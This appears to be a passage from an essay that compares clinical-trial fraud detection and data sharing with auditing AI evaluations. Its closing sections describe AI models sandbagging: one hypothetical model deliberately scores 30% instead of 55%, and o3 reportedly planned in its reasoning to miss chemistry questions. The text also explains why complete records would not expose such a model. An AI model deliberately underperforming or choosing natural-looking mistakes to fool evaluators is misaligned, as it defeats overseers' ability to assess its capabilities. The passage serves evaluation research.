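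A typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 cells, while a typical manuscript gave five averages for each group of patients at the start of the trial. A fabricator who has to invent more numbers has more chances to leave a pattern. In one trial, Carlisle sorted 536 patients by age, height and weight and saw that someone had copied blocks of data. The journal had already published that trial after five revisions. Another team explained that a medical student had made up its data. Three trials by one group shared some patients, with details such as age or height changed. Carlisle noticed this only after opening the three spreadsheets together.

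A manuscript alone can occasionally reveal false data. One reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even numbers are equally likely and the counts are independent, the chance of this is about one in four billion. Carlisle also tested whether the groups' starting averages were more alike or more different than random assignment would produce, but 84% of the trials with false data passed at the usual threshold for suspicion.

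Carlisle knew each trial's country and authors while judging it, and admits that this may have magnified any bias. In an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) pointed out that no second person rated the trials independently. Carlisle caught crude manipulation, but more skilful fabricators could have gone undetected. Bramley and colleagues later reviewed 209 trials from the final year and found that the journal had patient-level data for all 35 that were fatally flawed. Because they relied on the journal's original investigations, their review does not confirm Carlisle's judgments.

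### Why published reanalyses overturn more results than shared data do

Researchers with patient-level data can also repeat a trial's analysis. Two studies that counted how often this changes the result seem to disagree.

Ebrahim and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, searched the medical literature and found 37 published reanalyses. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article about which patients doctors should treat. Nine favoured treating more patients, one fewer, and three different ones. Naudet and colleagues (2018) started from 37 trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that required authors to share data. They obtained usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14 (82%). In two of the other three, they found errors that left the conclusions much the same. The third article described its methods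 too vaguely for anyone to repeat them.

One reason for the difference is that Ebrahim's team could count only published reanalyses. Suppose researchers reanalyse 100 trials and reach a new conclusion in 10. If journals publish all 10 of those but only 18 of the 90 that confirm the original, then 10 of the 28 published reanalyses, or 36%, change the conclusion. A figure of 35% is therefore compatible with a true rate near 10%.

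The teams also asked different questions. Many of the 37 reanalyses in Ebrahim's study used other statistical methods or defined the outcome differently, and only five came from entirely independent authors. Naudet's team repeated the original analysis to see whether the same data gave the same answer. Study 329's main outcomes would have passed that test, even though its article misled readers.

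*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* tried the same kind of check on 62 main trials behind European drug approvals. The researchers got data for only ten trials and reproduced the conclusions of all ten. They found no switching of main outcomes. However, one article on esketamine, a treatment for depression, presented a result for a lower dose that the trial's plan ruled out testing once the higher dose had failed.

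Together, the two studies reanalyzed 26 trials and overturned none of the results. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of overturned results could still be as high as about 12%, and this limit applies only to trials whose owners share data. Owners who refuse may have more to hide, or may lack the time to prepare the files.

Repeating an analysis also doesn't check whether the data are real. The medical student's invented numbers could have produced exactly the averages in the manuscript, so the trial could have passed Naudet's test and still failed Carlisle's.

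### Europe's pilot with raw trial data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been testing whether patient-level data would help its reviewers. Companies already submit each patient's results, but as PDFs that reviewers can't easily analyse. In September 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies volunteer the data in a form that statistical software can read. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) reports that by December 2023 the agency had screened 36 applications and included five in the pilot.

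The only detailed results so far come from a survey of participants, which received 47 of 74 possible responses. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that 83% of respondents saw some added value in using the data to assess drugs. They thought reviewers could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company, and that the data helped most with complex applications or a disputed balance of benefit and risk. 93% saw added value in using the data to choose which trial sites to inspect. The agency also found it needed more statisticians and programmers.

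These are opinions from volunteers, some of whom ran the pilot. The agency has not reported how often the data changed a decision, so the pilot gives no rate to compare with Turner's or Carlisle's.

Europe is nevertheless moving toward routine submission. Its pilot had grown to thirteen applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026). EMA's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) schedules the move by 2028 and a follow-up report for the second quarter of 2027. Under new EU pharmaceutical law, which applies from 2028, every application to market a new drug is expected to include electronic patient-level data, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2025).

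### What AI developers have in common with drug companies

In both fields, the organisation that profits from a good result also runs many of the tests and keeps the records. AI developers have more freedom to choose which results to report, because no regulator receives a list of their planned tests. They can also test more cheaply, which gives them more results to choose from. The drugs in Turner's older group averaged about six trials each, with many patients per trial, while Meta tried 27 private variants on one leaderboard before a single release.

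In both fields, a summary also hides how results were produced. An average score on a hacking test doesn't show which runs succeeded by crashing the server, just as an average blood pressure doesn't show copied rows. Carlisle's results are a good argument for giving AI evaluators every answer and transcript instead of a table of scores, but they are weaker evidence of how much those evaluators would find. Much of what Carlisle caught was invented data, and Ioannidis expects such crude errors to be less common in industry trials that regulators will review, where the greater dangers are misleading comparisons and selective reporting. The public cases of misreported AI results also mostly involve real scores rather than invented ones.

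The third similarity is that readers can't detect an omission from what a company publishes. Nobody could have found the five missing vilazodone trials by rereading the published ones. Turner's method would work just as well on AI evaluations if a complete list of tests existed. But a register of AI tests would have to be specific. Of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues reviewed, 93% were in a public register, but only 79% had a main outcome that matched the registered one, and only 5% had registered an analysis plan detailed enough to check. An AI developer could similarly register "a virology test" and decide later which prompt format and model version to report.

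Even so, the rates found in drug research can't serve as estimates for AI companies. Turner's team measured exaggerated benefits, which resemble inflated benchmark scores. Hidden results from tests of whether a model is dangerous are more like hidden side effects. On side effects, the team reports only that articles on the older antidepressants often described serious harms incompletely.

### Re-running a test, and forcing a company to share

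Reviewers of a finished drug trial can't repeat it with the same patients under the same conditions, and a new trial may take years. An AI evaluator can often rerun a test in an afternoon, so an evaluator who wants only to check whether a published score holds up needs old records less than medical reviewers do. Rerunning doesn't help with a test the evaluator has never heard of.

Drug regulators can also compel companies to share records. The EMA's scientific committee can already demand patient-level data during a review, and the pilot's data followed CDISC, a widely used set of standards for formatting trial results. AI evaluators mostly depend on voluntary agreements, and there is no format for evaluation logs that all developers must use. A log that omits the prompt settings or model version could be about as little use to evaluators as the EMA's PDFs.

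Evidence from medicine suggests that voluntary policies may lead to little data sharing. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals that required researchers to state whether they would share data. Researchers said they would for 334 trials (68.6%), but only two trials had anonymised patient-level data on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before such a policy with 65 from after it and found no association between the policy and sharing.

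Legal duties to report results can also fail, and Turner and colleagues note that US authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected under the 2007 law on reporting trial results. The FDA's files were complete because a company that withheld trials could not get its drug approved. AI developers rarely need an approval that depends on full disclosure, so an evaluator who relies on their goodwill will probably learn less than Turner's team did.

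### Why complete records would not expose a sandbagging model

Patients in drug trials may feel better because they expect to, or tell a doctor what the doctor wants to hear, but they don't coordinate their symptoms to get a drug approved. Trials also commonly hide from patients which treatment they received. Drug reviewers can therefore assume that an honest, complete record shows roughly what the drug did.

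A complete and accurate record of a sandbagging model's answers can still mislead. Suppose the company ran the virology exam twenty times on the model that scored 30% but could have scored 55%. It got about 30% each time and gave an evaluator all the answers. The evaluator would find no missing runs and would get 30% again when recalculating the score. The records would pass every check that Turner's and Naudet's teams made, because nobody altered or withheld anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel than any of the drug cases, since a full record of their laboratory tests would have shown only low emissions.

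Carlisle's method applies slightly better to AI. An evaluator who has a model's individual answers can look for unnatural patterns, which might catch a clumsy sandbagger but probably not one as good at imitation as Cedar. Carlisle also benefited from surprise, because many authors had no reason to expect anyone to check their spreadsheets. Fabricators who know about the check can fabricate more convincing data, and a model that recognises a test can choose more natural mistakes.

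Records help when they cover more than test results. Training data might show that a developer taught its model to fail, and o3's written reasoning showed it planning to miss chemistry questions. The drug studies provide little evidence of how often either kind of record would reveal sandbagging, because drug trials have no equivalent of training data or a model's reasoning. To find out whether a model can do better than its recorded results, an evaluator has to change the model or its situation and test it again. The evidence for this approach comes from the fine-tuning experiments.
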